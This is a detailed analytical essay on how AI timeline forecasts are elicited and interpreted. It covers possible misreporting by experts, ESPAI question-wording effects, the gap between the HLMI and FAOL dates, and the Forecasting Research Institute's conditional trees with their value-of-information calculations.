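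### Pulls on AI forecasters

Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Yudkowsky thinks bad memories of these "AI winters" would stop people from naming early dates even when the signs were strong. Early dates are also riskier for a career. A researcher who said in 2020 that AGI would arrive by 2025 has already had to explain the mistake, while a colleague who said 2070 will have retired before that date can be checked.

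Founders and executives need investors, recruits and attention, and all three are easier to get if people think the product is about to change the world. *The Economist*, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims come with "at least one eye on marketing". This suspicion is sensible, but it doesn't show that any particular executive believes a later date than he gives. Executives can also have reasons to tone down their claims. If Coxon is right that they hide their fears from the press, the same company may want to sound exciting to investors and sober to reporters.

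Communities that worry about the dangers of AI may have their own bias toward short timelines. If AGI is near, their work is urgent, and a member who says 2070 may seem not to have grasped the problem. Many members also lack the time to build a model, so they adopt the date of a prominent forecaster they trust. That can be reasonable, and they may sincerely believe the result. But if forty people take their date from one forecaster, an outsider who counts them as forty independent opinions is seriously mistaken. This account of risk communities is plausible but conjectural.

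Selection can produce the same pattern without any pressure. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, warns in its forecast review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus seem to come from people who are "unusually into AI". When 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same definition of AGI in 2022, their median was a 25% chance by 2048, much later than the Metaculus forecast. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so part of the gap may be due to timing. Selection could explain the rest even if everyone answered sincerely, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to forecast it.

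### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

The gap between the timelines given by the heads of AI companies and those given by everyone else is what most often makes people suspect salesmanship. Murphy and her co-authors collected what four of these company heads had said in public.

| Speaker | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human by the end of 2025, and maybe all humans by 2027 or 2028 |
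| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI maybe within five to ten years, possibly at the lower end |

In the summer of 2025, LEAP's experts assigned probabilities to three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, which comes closest to these forecasts, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. On average, they gave it 23%, and gave 28% to a "slow" description in which AI is a useful assistant and little more. They were predicting how the panel would judge the matter in 2030, so these figures only approximate the chances of each outcome.

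The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports dates that the same panel gave in April and May 2026. The median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Someone who held exactly the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. She would think AGI more likely than not by about 2057, interpolating between the institute's published points. The panel is therefore even further from the executives than its median dates suggest.

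However, the leaders and the LEAP panellists were forecasting different things, and Murphy and her co-authors say that the leaders' claims and the LEAP questions are not directly comparable. To count as AGI in LEAP's questions, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most panellists must agree that it exists. An executive's prediction could come true years before all these conditions were met.

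Selection must account for some of what remains. People who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it, so the heads of these companies would probably give early dates even if they answered anonymously. Their early access to new systems may also contribute. If private knowledge were the main reason for their early dates, LEAP's industry members should have given earlier forecasts than its academics, since the panel includes technical staff from frontier companies. Murphy and her co-authors found only small differences between types of expert, and few were statistically significant. This is some evidence against the private-knowledge explanation, though many in the industry group may have no special access, and a chief executive sees more than most of his staff.

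Hassabis gave the latest date of the four, and his laboratory belongs to Google, so he has less need to impress outside investors. This is consistent with fundraising leading people to state earlier dates, but four people are far too few to establish that, and Hassabis competes for recruits like everyone else.

The panel can also be wrong, so someone whose forecast differs from its median isn't necessarily exaggerating. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts had expected by December had happened by early May. Musk may likewise have believed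 his forecast that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, even though the LEAP experts who still placed AGI decades ahead evidently didn't think it had come true.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

One survey has data on whether AI researchers misjudge one another, although it was about machine consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 825 American adults. It asked when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The consent form promised the researchers anonymity. Each researcher gave a personal forecast, then guessed the median forecast of other AI researchers and of the public.

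Some answered fixed-years questions and others fixed-probabilities questions. Only the fixed-years format showed a gap in the typical guess about colleagues.

| Question to AI researchers | Median of their own answers | Median guess of what AI researchers would say |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system exists by 2034 | 25% | 50% |
| Year by which the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |

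The first row looks like pluralistic ignorance, with researchers overestimating how convinced their colleagues are. If so, their mistake is the opposite of the one in the usual story about AI, in which researchers keep quiet because they think their colleagues expect a long wait. Someone who moved her answer towards the imagined 50% would have privately believed a figure below the 25% she reported.

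The same numbers could also mean something very different. A reader's comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about another survey, points out that survey designers often ask about third parties to reduce social desirability bias. A respondent who is embarrassed by her own opinion can attribute it to other people. On this reading, the 50% is closer to what the researchers privately believed, and the 25% is the number they were willing to give as their own.

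The second row makes both readings doubtful. A researcher who misjudged her colleagues or hid an early forecast should have done so in both formats, yet the typical guess about the year matched the typical forecast exactly. The average guess was later, at 2074, because a few people named very distant years. Perhaps many respondents wrote 50% because they had no idea what their colleagues thought. That explanation fits the public's guesses about the researchers' answer for 2034, which also had a median of 50%. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result comes from the question's format or from something particular to beliefs about machine consciousness.

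### Catching a misreport

Direct evidence that AI experts misstate their timelines is very thin, and none of the evidence here shows an expert believing one date and giving another. Coxon and Yudkowsky offer only anecdotes. The studies of economists show that incentives can distort published forecasts, but they cover a profession that sells its forecasts. The gap between executives' timelines and LEAP's has several innocent explanations.

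An experiment could show much more clearly how an audience affects the dates experts give. In the simplest version, researchers would tell a random half of the respondents that their names will appear beside their dates, promise the rest anonymity, and look for a systematic difference between the two groups' answers. The main difficulty is that people with embarrassing views might refuse to take part under their own names, so the groups would no longer be alike.

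A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without requiring any of them to admit it. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as "I expect AGI within ten years." If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell who they are. If only 25% agree when asked openly, about 15% are hiding their view. To look for hidden scepticism at an AI company, the experimenter would instead add a statement that AGI is more than thirty years away.

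The method needs many respondents because answers to the harmless statements add noise. If individual counts typically vary by about one, two groups of 500 would estimate the hidden share only to within 12 percentage points either way, which is barely enough to detect a 15-point gap. With the 2023 ESPAI's 2,778 respondents, the margin would be about seven points. Even then, the experiment would detect only those who know they are shading their answers, since a self-deceived researcher would count the statements just as he would answer openly.

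## How far do expert timelines move when the wording changes?

Researchers can also look for made-up answers by changing the question while keeping the audience the same. AI Impacts has done this in every round of ESPAI by randomly assigning respondents different wordings. Researchers with settled forecasts should give consistent answers whatever the wording, but the average answers differ by decades.

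### From three answers to one year

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to fixed-years questions and half to fixed-probabilities questions, keeping each person on the same format throughout to avoid confusion. They also randomly assigned the milestone, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Random groups of this size should hold nearly the same views on average, so if their answers differ by decades, the questions must be the cause.

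The comparison depends on few people skipping the questions they found far-fetched. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when machines will be able to do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%.

Each respondent sees only one wording, so the survey can't measure how many researchers have a stable forecast. If the average moves by 17 years, perhaps everyone would have changed their answer a little, or perhaps half the respondents have a firm view and the rest would have changed theirs a lot.

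The smooth curve that the analysts fit to each respondent's three points is a gamma distribution, one of a family of curves that start at zero, climb and level off at 100%:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, θ (theta) stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer finds the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared differences in probability between the curve and the respondent's three points. Averaging these curves can give a 50% date that no respondent would choose. For example, if one researcher gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2047 and another gives it 20%, their average reaches 50% in 2047.

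A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some poor fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of thousands to 1. He attributes this to fitting the curves by squared differences, which treats a miss of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same miss near 50%. But when he used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

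### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, respondents who were asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put that point 17 years away. Respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave answers that put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two groups' forecasts with equal weight to get the published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

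The 17-year difference is larger than the widely noticed change between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Wording can't explain that change, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from round to round. In 2023, even the format that gave the later date put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. So ESPAI is better evidence that researchers' forecasts moved after ChatGPT came out than of the year they expect HLMI.

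The fitted curves aren't responsible for the difference between formats either, because it already appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated. These are the medians for 2023:

| What respondents had to supply | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
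| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

For HLMI, the typical person naming a year reached 50% after 20 years. The typical person naming a probability gave only 30% for the same year and reached 50% after 40. (The longest period for HLMI is 40 years rather than 50 because of a mistake in an early round, which AI Impacts has repeated to keep the rounds comparable.)

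The difference is even more striking for a single job. Asked about retail salespeople, the typical respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Although respondents were assigned to the groups at random, about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner. Answers also varied widely within the fixed-years group, where the middle half of the answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%.

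Grace and colleagues had already seen these effects in 2016, in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. They found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. Averaging is reasonable when it's unclear which format is better, but it doesn't remove the error if one is much more accurate than the other.

The 2016 answers may now help settle this. Respondents in the fixed-years group gave probabilities for the following ten years, which ended in mid-2026. The survey covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and translating languages, and on average respondents expected 20 of them within the decade. Someone could check which format gave better forecasts of these milestones. The result might not carry over to HLMI, since a researcher may know a lot about translation but have only a vague idea about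 machines that can do everything.

It is also unclear why people give later dates when asked how likely a milestone is within a set number of years than when asked how many years it will take to reach a set probability. Perhaps they assume that the milestone belongs somewhere in the range of years offered, but the FAOL answers don't fit that explanation. People who chose their own years put an even chance of FAOL 70 years away, so offering 10, 20 and 50 years should have made it look closer. Instead, the typical answer from people given those years was a 10% chance within 50 years, while those who chose their own years reached 10% after 40.

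A better explanation may be that the fixed-probabilities format assumes the event will happen. A sceptic asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90% can write "never", but the wording encourages a number. In the fixed-years format, she can write 0% or 5%. The HLMI answers fit this explanation, because sceptical answers were more common in the fixed-years group. At least 15% of that group gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance within 40 years, while about 85% of the other group thought the chance would reach 10% within 20 years. This explanation is still a conjecture, and the fixed-years format doesn't always give the later date. When researchers in Dreksler et al.'s survey on machine consciousness guessed their colleagues' forecasts, the fixed-years format gave an even chance by 2034, and the fixed-probabilities format gave 2050.

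These results suggest that many respondents worked out their answers on the spot, but they don't show that respondents know nothing. A researcher could be confident that machines will fold laundry long before they prove important theorems, without having a precise date for either. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists inconsistency between wordings first among the survey's serious limitations and calls the forecasts "rough estimates". She defends publishing them by arguing that governments already act on some guess about AI, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

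Changing the definition sometimes makes little difference. The 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used a looser definition than ESPAI, with "every or almost every task" and no requirement that machines be cheaper, which should have produced earlier dates. Yet its respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, against 2061 in the 2016 ESPAI. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 participants. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076 under the looser definition, although the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant. Respondents may have read both definitions as "human-level AI".

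### Every task or every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger than the gap between formats, and it has appeared in all four rounds. The last round is the least documented. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results came out.

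| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years away) | 2138 (122 years away) | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 (18 years away) | 2098 (74 years away) | 56 years | 4.1 |

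Some of these dates differ by a year or two between publications because the analysts changed their code and cleaned the data again. For example, Grace and colleagues now give 2136 as the FAOL date from the 2016 survey.

The gap has nearly halved since 2022, but researchers are no more consistent in relative terms, because the wait for HLMI has shrunk just as fast and they still put FAOL about four times as far away. The trend from 2016 to 2022 also depends on the question. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so a journalist could have reported in 2022 that AI researchers had become more pessimistic about progress, or that they had hardly changed their minds.

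The published gap of 69 years probably exaggerates how differently people answered. In the raw answers for 2023, the respondents who named years put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away and an even chance of FAOL 70 years away, a gap of 50 years. The other 19 years come largely from the other half of the respondents, who gave probabilities for FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%, so most of them never said when they expected an even chance. The analysts had to estimate that date by extending a curve far beyond the last point.

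When the curve reaches 50% depends on its shape. For a respondent who gave exactly those median answers, a gamma curve reaches 50% about 150 years after the survey. A log-normal curve, also a standard choice, fits the same answers about as well but takes more than 200 years. The respondent said only that FAOL is unlikely within 50 years. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve makes little difference to the average over all respondents, so it affects individual forecasts more than the published date, although that date still includes many individual dates that nobody gave.

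### Why jobs come later than tasks

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but offer several possible explanations. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay suggests another. If researchers answer according to how an outcome sounds, they may put FAOL later because a world without jobs sounds more drastic than one with capable machines. Each explanation has implications for other answers in the survey, so we can partly test them.

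Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that researchers expected machines to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027 and at working in retail by 2031. These jobs employ huge numbers of people, and predicting their disappearance is politically sensitive, so if the thought of job losses makes researchers give late dates, it should have done so here. The respondents gave a really late date only for their own occupation. They put the automation of AI research between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied as undergraduates.

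The answer about AI research is a problem for several of the explanations. An AI researcher's job consists of tasks, and HLMI requires machines to do every task, so AI research can't take longer to automate than HLMI. Yet respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124. Much of the gap therefore appears when the survey asks about one difficult job, before respondents consider machines doing every job.

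Researchers may well overrate how hard their own work is, as a defender of Yudkowsky's explanation could argue. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. But people also know the difficult parts of their own work better than those of other people's work. And even if researchers do overrate their work, the cause would be professional pride, not the social meaning of unemployment that Yudkowsky's explanation relies on.

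The order of the questions could matter too. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named their own example of a job that would be hard to automate. The HLMI question came without such a list. Someone who has just said that mathematicians won't be automated until 2100 can't consistently give an earlier date for FAOL, but may not think of mathematicians at all when reading "every task" in the HLMI question. If this explanation is right, respondents would give later dates for HLMI after thinking about very hard tasks.

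The survey gives some reason to doubt that thinking of hard examples is enough. In 2023, respondents also dated 39 specific tasks, some of them very hard. They gave 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. These dates are close to the 24 years for HLMI and nowhere near the 93 years for FAOL. They aren't perfectly consistent with HLMI, since "every task" should include the open problem, but a three-year discrepancy between different groups of respondents is minor. So when the survey describes demanding work as a task, researchers put it about two decades away, and when it describes similar work as an occupation, they put it much further off. (The occupation figures by region are from 2016, and the date for AI researchers has moved earlier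 since.)

Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents could allow for wars, pandemics and economic collapse when answering about FAOL. We can estimate how much disruption they would have to expect for this difference to produce the gap.

Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and let d be the probability of a disruption by 2037 that is serious enough to stop it. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI about a 20% chance by 2031 if there was no disruption, so they gave it at least 20% by 2037. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. The chance that the event happens at all must be at least the chance that there is no disruption and that the event then happens:

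10% ≥ (1 − d) × 20%

So d is at least 50%, which means the typical respondent would have to think a catastrophe for science within 14 years is at least as likely as not. This bound is rough because it applies to averages across many people. Nobody in the survey had to state this probability, but it would be very surprising if AI researchers were that gloomy about the near future and their other answers didn't show it. The instruction may explain a few years of the gap, but hardly most of it.

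Some respondents may have read FAOL as a question about adoption, as Sarma and colleagues did, and Grace and colleagues suspect this from their tests of the questions. If this were the main cause of the gap, jobs that employers would automate quickly should have early dates. AI research is about the best example of such a job, since the employers build the systems, but it had one of the latest dates. A fixed adoption lag would also have kept the gap constant from round to round, but the gap has varied between 56 and 104 years.

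Another misreading Grace and colleagues mention is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". A respondent who saw robotics as the obstacle would have named plumbers or carpenters, but the five most common categories in the list of last jobs were computing and mathematics, the sciences, healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Healthcare includes surgeons and nurses, but most of the other jobs in these categories involve little difficult physical work.

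Adamczewski noticed a pattern that supports the misreading explanation more generally. For the years 2080 and 2100, the FAOL probabilities split into two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%, while the HLMI answers never split so clearly. If every respondent had felt slightly uncomfortable about predicting mass unemployment, we would expect all the answers to shift somewhat later. We would see two clusters if some respondents had answered about feasibility and others about adoption. But the clusters could also arise if everyone read the question correctly and disagreed by a century or more about the date, because most curves would then be close to 0% or 100% in any given year.

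Finally, a job may really be more than its tasks. An AI researcher decides which problems are worth her time, notices when a project has gone wrong, and takes responsibility for the result. A respondent may think of a task as having a clear beginning and end, like the items on the survey's list, and of a job as including everything that connects those tasks. This would explain why respondents give a later date for AI research than for writing a machine-learning paper. It is also consistent with the gap persisting over eight years.

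But this difference can't justify the 69-year gap under ESPAI's definitions. Human workers also decide what to work on, so machines that do *every* task better than people must do that too. If respondents left such work out when they answered about HLMI, their date for HLMI as defined would be later than 2047. If others read FAOL as requiring adoption, 2116 is too late for what the question describes. Either mistake would widen the gap, so there is no reason to treat one date as accurate and the other as distorted. A third estimate, based on how far respondents thought their own areas of AI had come, was 19 years, which is close to the HLMI date. However, it could be too early for the same reason if researchers measure progress in their areas by the tasks that systems can do.

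I would give the most weight to the distinction between tasks and jobs, whether or not respondents had good reasons for it, and the least to fear of disruption. The survey can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the FAOL question always comes with its list of occupations and without the instruction about disruption. AI Impacts could separate them by giving the instruction to a random half of the FAOL group and moving the list of occupations to the end for another random half. It could also ask the same people both questions and have them explain any difference in their answers. But each change would make the new round harder to compare with earlier ones, and comparability over time is one of the survey's main strengths.

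### One range instead of two dates

People who read about the survey mostly see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Seven of them reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that the public mostly hears the earlier date, HLMI, even if no researcher skewed an answer.

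Adamczewski therefore treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving each wording equal weight. He also uses the median of the curves instead of their average, so for each year half the respondents give a higher probability than the combined one. This analysis gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends that journalists report the range from 2048 to 2103 and leave out 2073.

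The range describes a typical respondent's uncertainty, not the disagreement between respondents, which is far wider. The middle half of individual probabilities runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

Adamczewski's range, 2048 to 2103, is also surprisingly narrow. It covers 55 years, while the 20% to 80% range under the original method covers 79 years for HLMI alone (2031 to 2110) and extends to 2843 for FAOL. Adding the FAOL answers to the HLMI answers should increase the uncertainty, but he combines them using the median, which produces a more concentrated forecast because it ignores how extreme the extreme answers are. He says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement on the average. Someone who quotes 2048 to 2103 is relying on that choice as well as on the researchers' answers.

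Combining the questions is even more debatable. The combined date, 2073, is a fair compromise between two imperfect measurements if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but it is the date of neither if respondents had two different events in mind. Adamczewski replies that the original analysts already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and that anyone who objects to combining wordings should object to that too. But those formats differ only in what respondents have to fill in, while "task" and "occupation" may mean different things to them. His advice to report two points on the curve is equally sound whether HLMI and FAOL are combined or reported separately.

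### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The most extreme wording effect in this area comes from a question about AI's danger, not its timing. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates from the general public, not AI experts, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they were first shown the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out.

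The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the examples or the answer format had the larger effect. The examples may have helped people who had no feel for small probabilities, but they may also have led people to think the right answer was tiny.

ESPAI also asks for percentages in its extinction questions, and its 2023 median was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a researcher who privately thought the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines had presumably had time to compare this risk with others, but their figures were similar to everyone else's or slightly higher. As far as she knows, only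 one study has found the effect.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers have a tiny probability in mind and enter it wrongly. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that some have no number in mind and write 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about". If they were asked for odds and given a lightning strike as a comparison, the same people might express the same vague attitude as one in ten thousand. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might exist among AI researchers to some degree, though the researchers' training in mathematics may protect them.

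This problem doesn't affect most timeline questions, because they deal with probabilities between 10% and 90%, where percentages and odds are about equally easy to use. It could still affect forecasts of the very near future. The median respondent in 2023 gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, which on a percentage scale could mean anything from one in three hundred to impossible.

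## How do conditional questions bring out the model behind a forecast?

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, and how likely it is if the other doesn't, so an expert has to say what her forecast depends on. This reveals more of what she had in mind than rewording a question does. When rewording moves the average date by decades, it shows only that the answers were unstable. The answers to conditional questions also have to fit together arithmetically, so researchers can check them for consistency long before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

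### When the parts don't add up

Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. An interviewer asks what would change her mind, and she picks the automation of AI research. She gives a 50% chance that AI systems will be doing this research by themselves by 2029. She puts AGI by 2035 at 70% if they are and 10% if they aren't.

These four numbers can't all be right. If AGI arrives by 2035, it does so either in a world with automated research by 2029 or in a world without it, and her overall probability has to be the sum of the two. This is the law of total probability:

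P(AGI) = P(automation) × P(AGI if automation) + P(no automation) × P(AGI if no automation)

Her own figures give 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, but she said 30%.

She can make her answers consistent in several ways. She might decide that 30% was hasty and raise it to 40%. If she is sure of the 30%, she could lower the chance of automation from a half to a third, or lower the chance of AGI given automation from 70% to 50%. Lowering only the 10% chance of AGI without automation wouldn't be enough, because the automation case alone contributes 35 percentage points to the total.

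Each repair reflects a different view of the field. If she cuts the chance of automation, she still thinks automated research would lead quickly to AGI but is less sure automation will come in time. If she cuts the 70% to 50%, she thinks some other obstacle, such as limited computing power, would still slow progress. The interviewer should therefore ask which number she wants to change and why, since her reason is better evidence of her model than the corrected total.

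The mismatch is harder to interpret if she gives no reason for it. She may have said 30% without much thought, or she may privately believe 40% and have chosen 30% because it sounds sober. In the second case, conditional questions might reveal her private view, because most departments have a respectable figure for AGI by 2035, but hardly anyone has heard one that is conditional on automated research by 2029. A founder who talks up his company might have the opposite mismatch, saying 60% in public while giving component probabilities that imply 40%.

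But the mistake can also be in the parts. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than the plain event it contains, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Our expert has done this too, since she gives 35% to automation *and* AGI but only 30% to AGI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecasters surveyed often made the same error at first. Eight of the 19 were superforecasters, who handle probabilities all the time, and the whole group was answering a research survey with no obvious audience to please. So when an expert's total is lower than her parts imply, that is only weak evidence that she is hiding an early date.

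### Building a conditional tree

McCaslin and her co-authors, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, turned this kind of questioning into a procedure that uses conditional trees. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today and branches on whether each event happens. Each path ends in a probability for the same distant outcome, which the researchers call the ultimate question.

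Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for a probability of extinction, without asking for reasons, and then for the main forces that could raise or lower it.

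Next, the interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability the most. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, which stopped people from naming something conclusive but absurdly improbable. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. Then they did the same for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, each time assuming the earlier events had happened too. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

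Most of these events were too vague to settle, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with definite conditions. Rewriting an event this way can change its meaning. One interviewee named the arrival of advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines these terms. The writers changed this to whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such an AI exists. Emailing Carlsmith could settle the new question, but the answer depends partly on how cautious he is.

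Finally, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers could then use the law of total probability to calculate the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. If our expert had answered this survey, she would have entered 30% for extinction overall, 50% for the event and 70% for extinction if it happens, and the calculated probability would have been −10%. The survey software checked for impossible answers like this and prompted people to revise them.

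A forecaster has to give many more answers for a tree with several events, because the events may be related. Four yes-or-no events have sixteen possible combinations, and the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if it occurs. Seven superforecasters did this for four of the highest-rated questions. The researchers thought it was too much work to ask of the experts, so they have only separate one-step trees for that group.

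### The value of an answer

To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculate how much a forecaster expects to learn from each one. They call this the value of information, or VOI. Let U be the ultimate event and c the earlier event. The calculation starts with a measure of how far a forecast moves when it goes from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecast doesn't move. A move from 1% to 10% counts for almost nine times as much as one from 41% to 50%, because ten times as likely is a bigger change of mind than slightly more likely. The value of information is the average movement over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

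VOI = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

Suppose our expert has raised her total to 40%. She would move to 70% if automated research arrives by 2029 (D = 0.184) and to 10% if it doesn't (D = 0.226). Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the value of information is the average, 0.205.

This number means little until it is compared with the value of the most informative thing she could learn, which is whether AGI will arrive by 2035. That value is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is her current forecast, and for 40% it comes to 0.673. Dividing 0.205 by 0.673 gives about 30%, so she expects the news about automated research to settle about 30% of her uncertainty about AGI. McCaslin and colleagues call this the percentage of maximum VOI. It allows a fairer comparison between people with very different forecasts, because someone who is nearly certain has little left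 to learn.

A question can score well because either answer would change the forecast somewhat, or because one unlikely answer would change it a lot. One superforecaster in the study put extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of voting, their bank accounts or the internet. If that happened, the superforecaster would raise their probability of extinction to 10%. The question scores 25% of the maximum, even though this person thinks the event is very unlikely. That is reasonable, since half of the extinction risk they see (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%) comes from cases where the event happens.

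### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

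All the questions scored low in absolute terms. The highest-rated one, about AI accidentally killing over a million people and the world failing to respond adequately, averaged 6.3% of the maximum. Popular questions such as whether an AI will pass a particular Turing test scored under 0.3%. People evidently enjoy forecasting many things that would barely affect their view of the long-run danger, though the researchers point out that the platforms weren't trying to find informative questions.

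The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The superforecasters first rated all 75 questions, spending a minute on each, and the researchers used these ratings, along with others from colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose most of the questions for the main survey. They chose the platform questions mainly by popularity. The study therefore mostly compared highly rated interview questions with popular platform questions, and the average interview question may not be as good as the ones tested.

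With eight raters, one person can also change the ranking. The question about people losing access to voting or banking ranked first for 2030, with an average score of 3.55%. Most of that comes from one superforecaster's score of 25%. Without it, the average would be about 0.5% and the question would drop to fifth. The interview questions as a group would still be several times as informative as the platform questions, but no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant.

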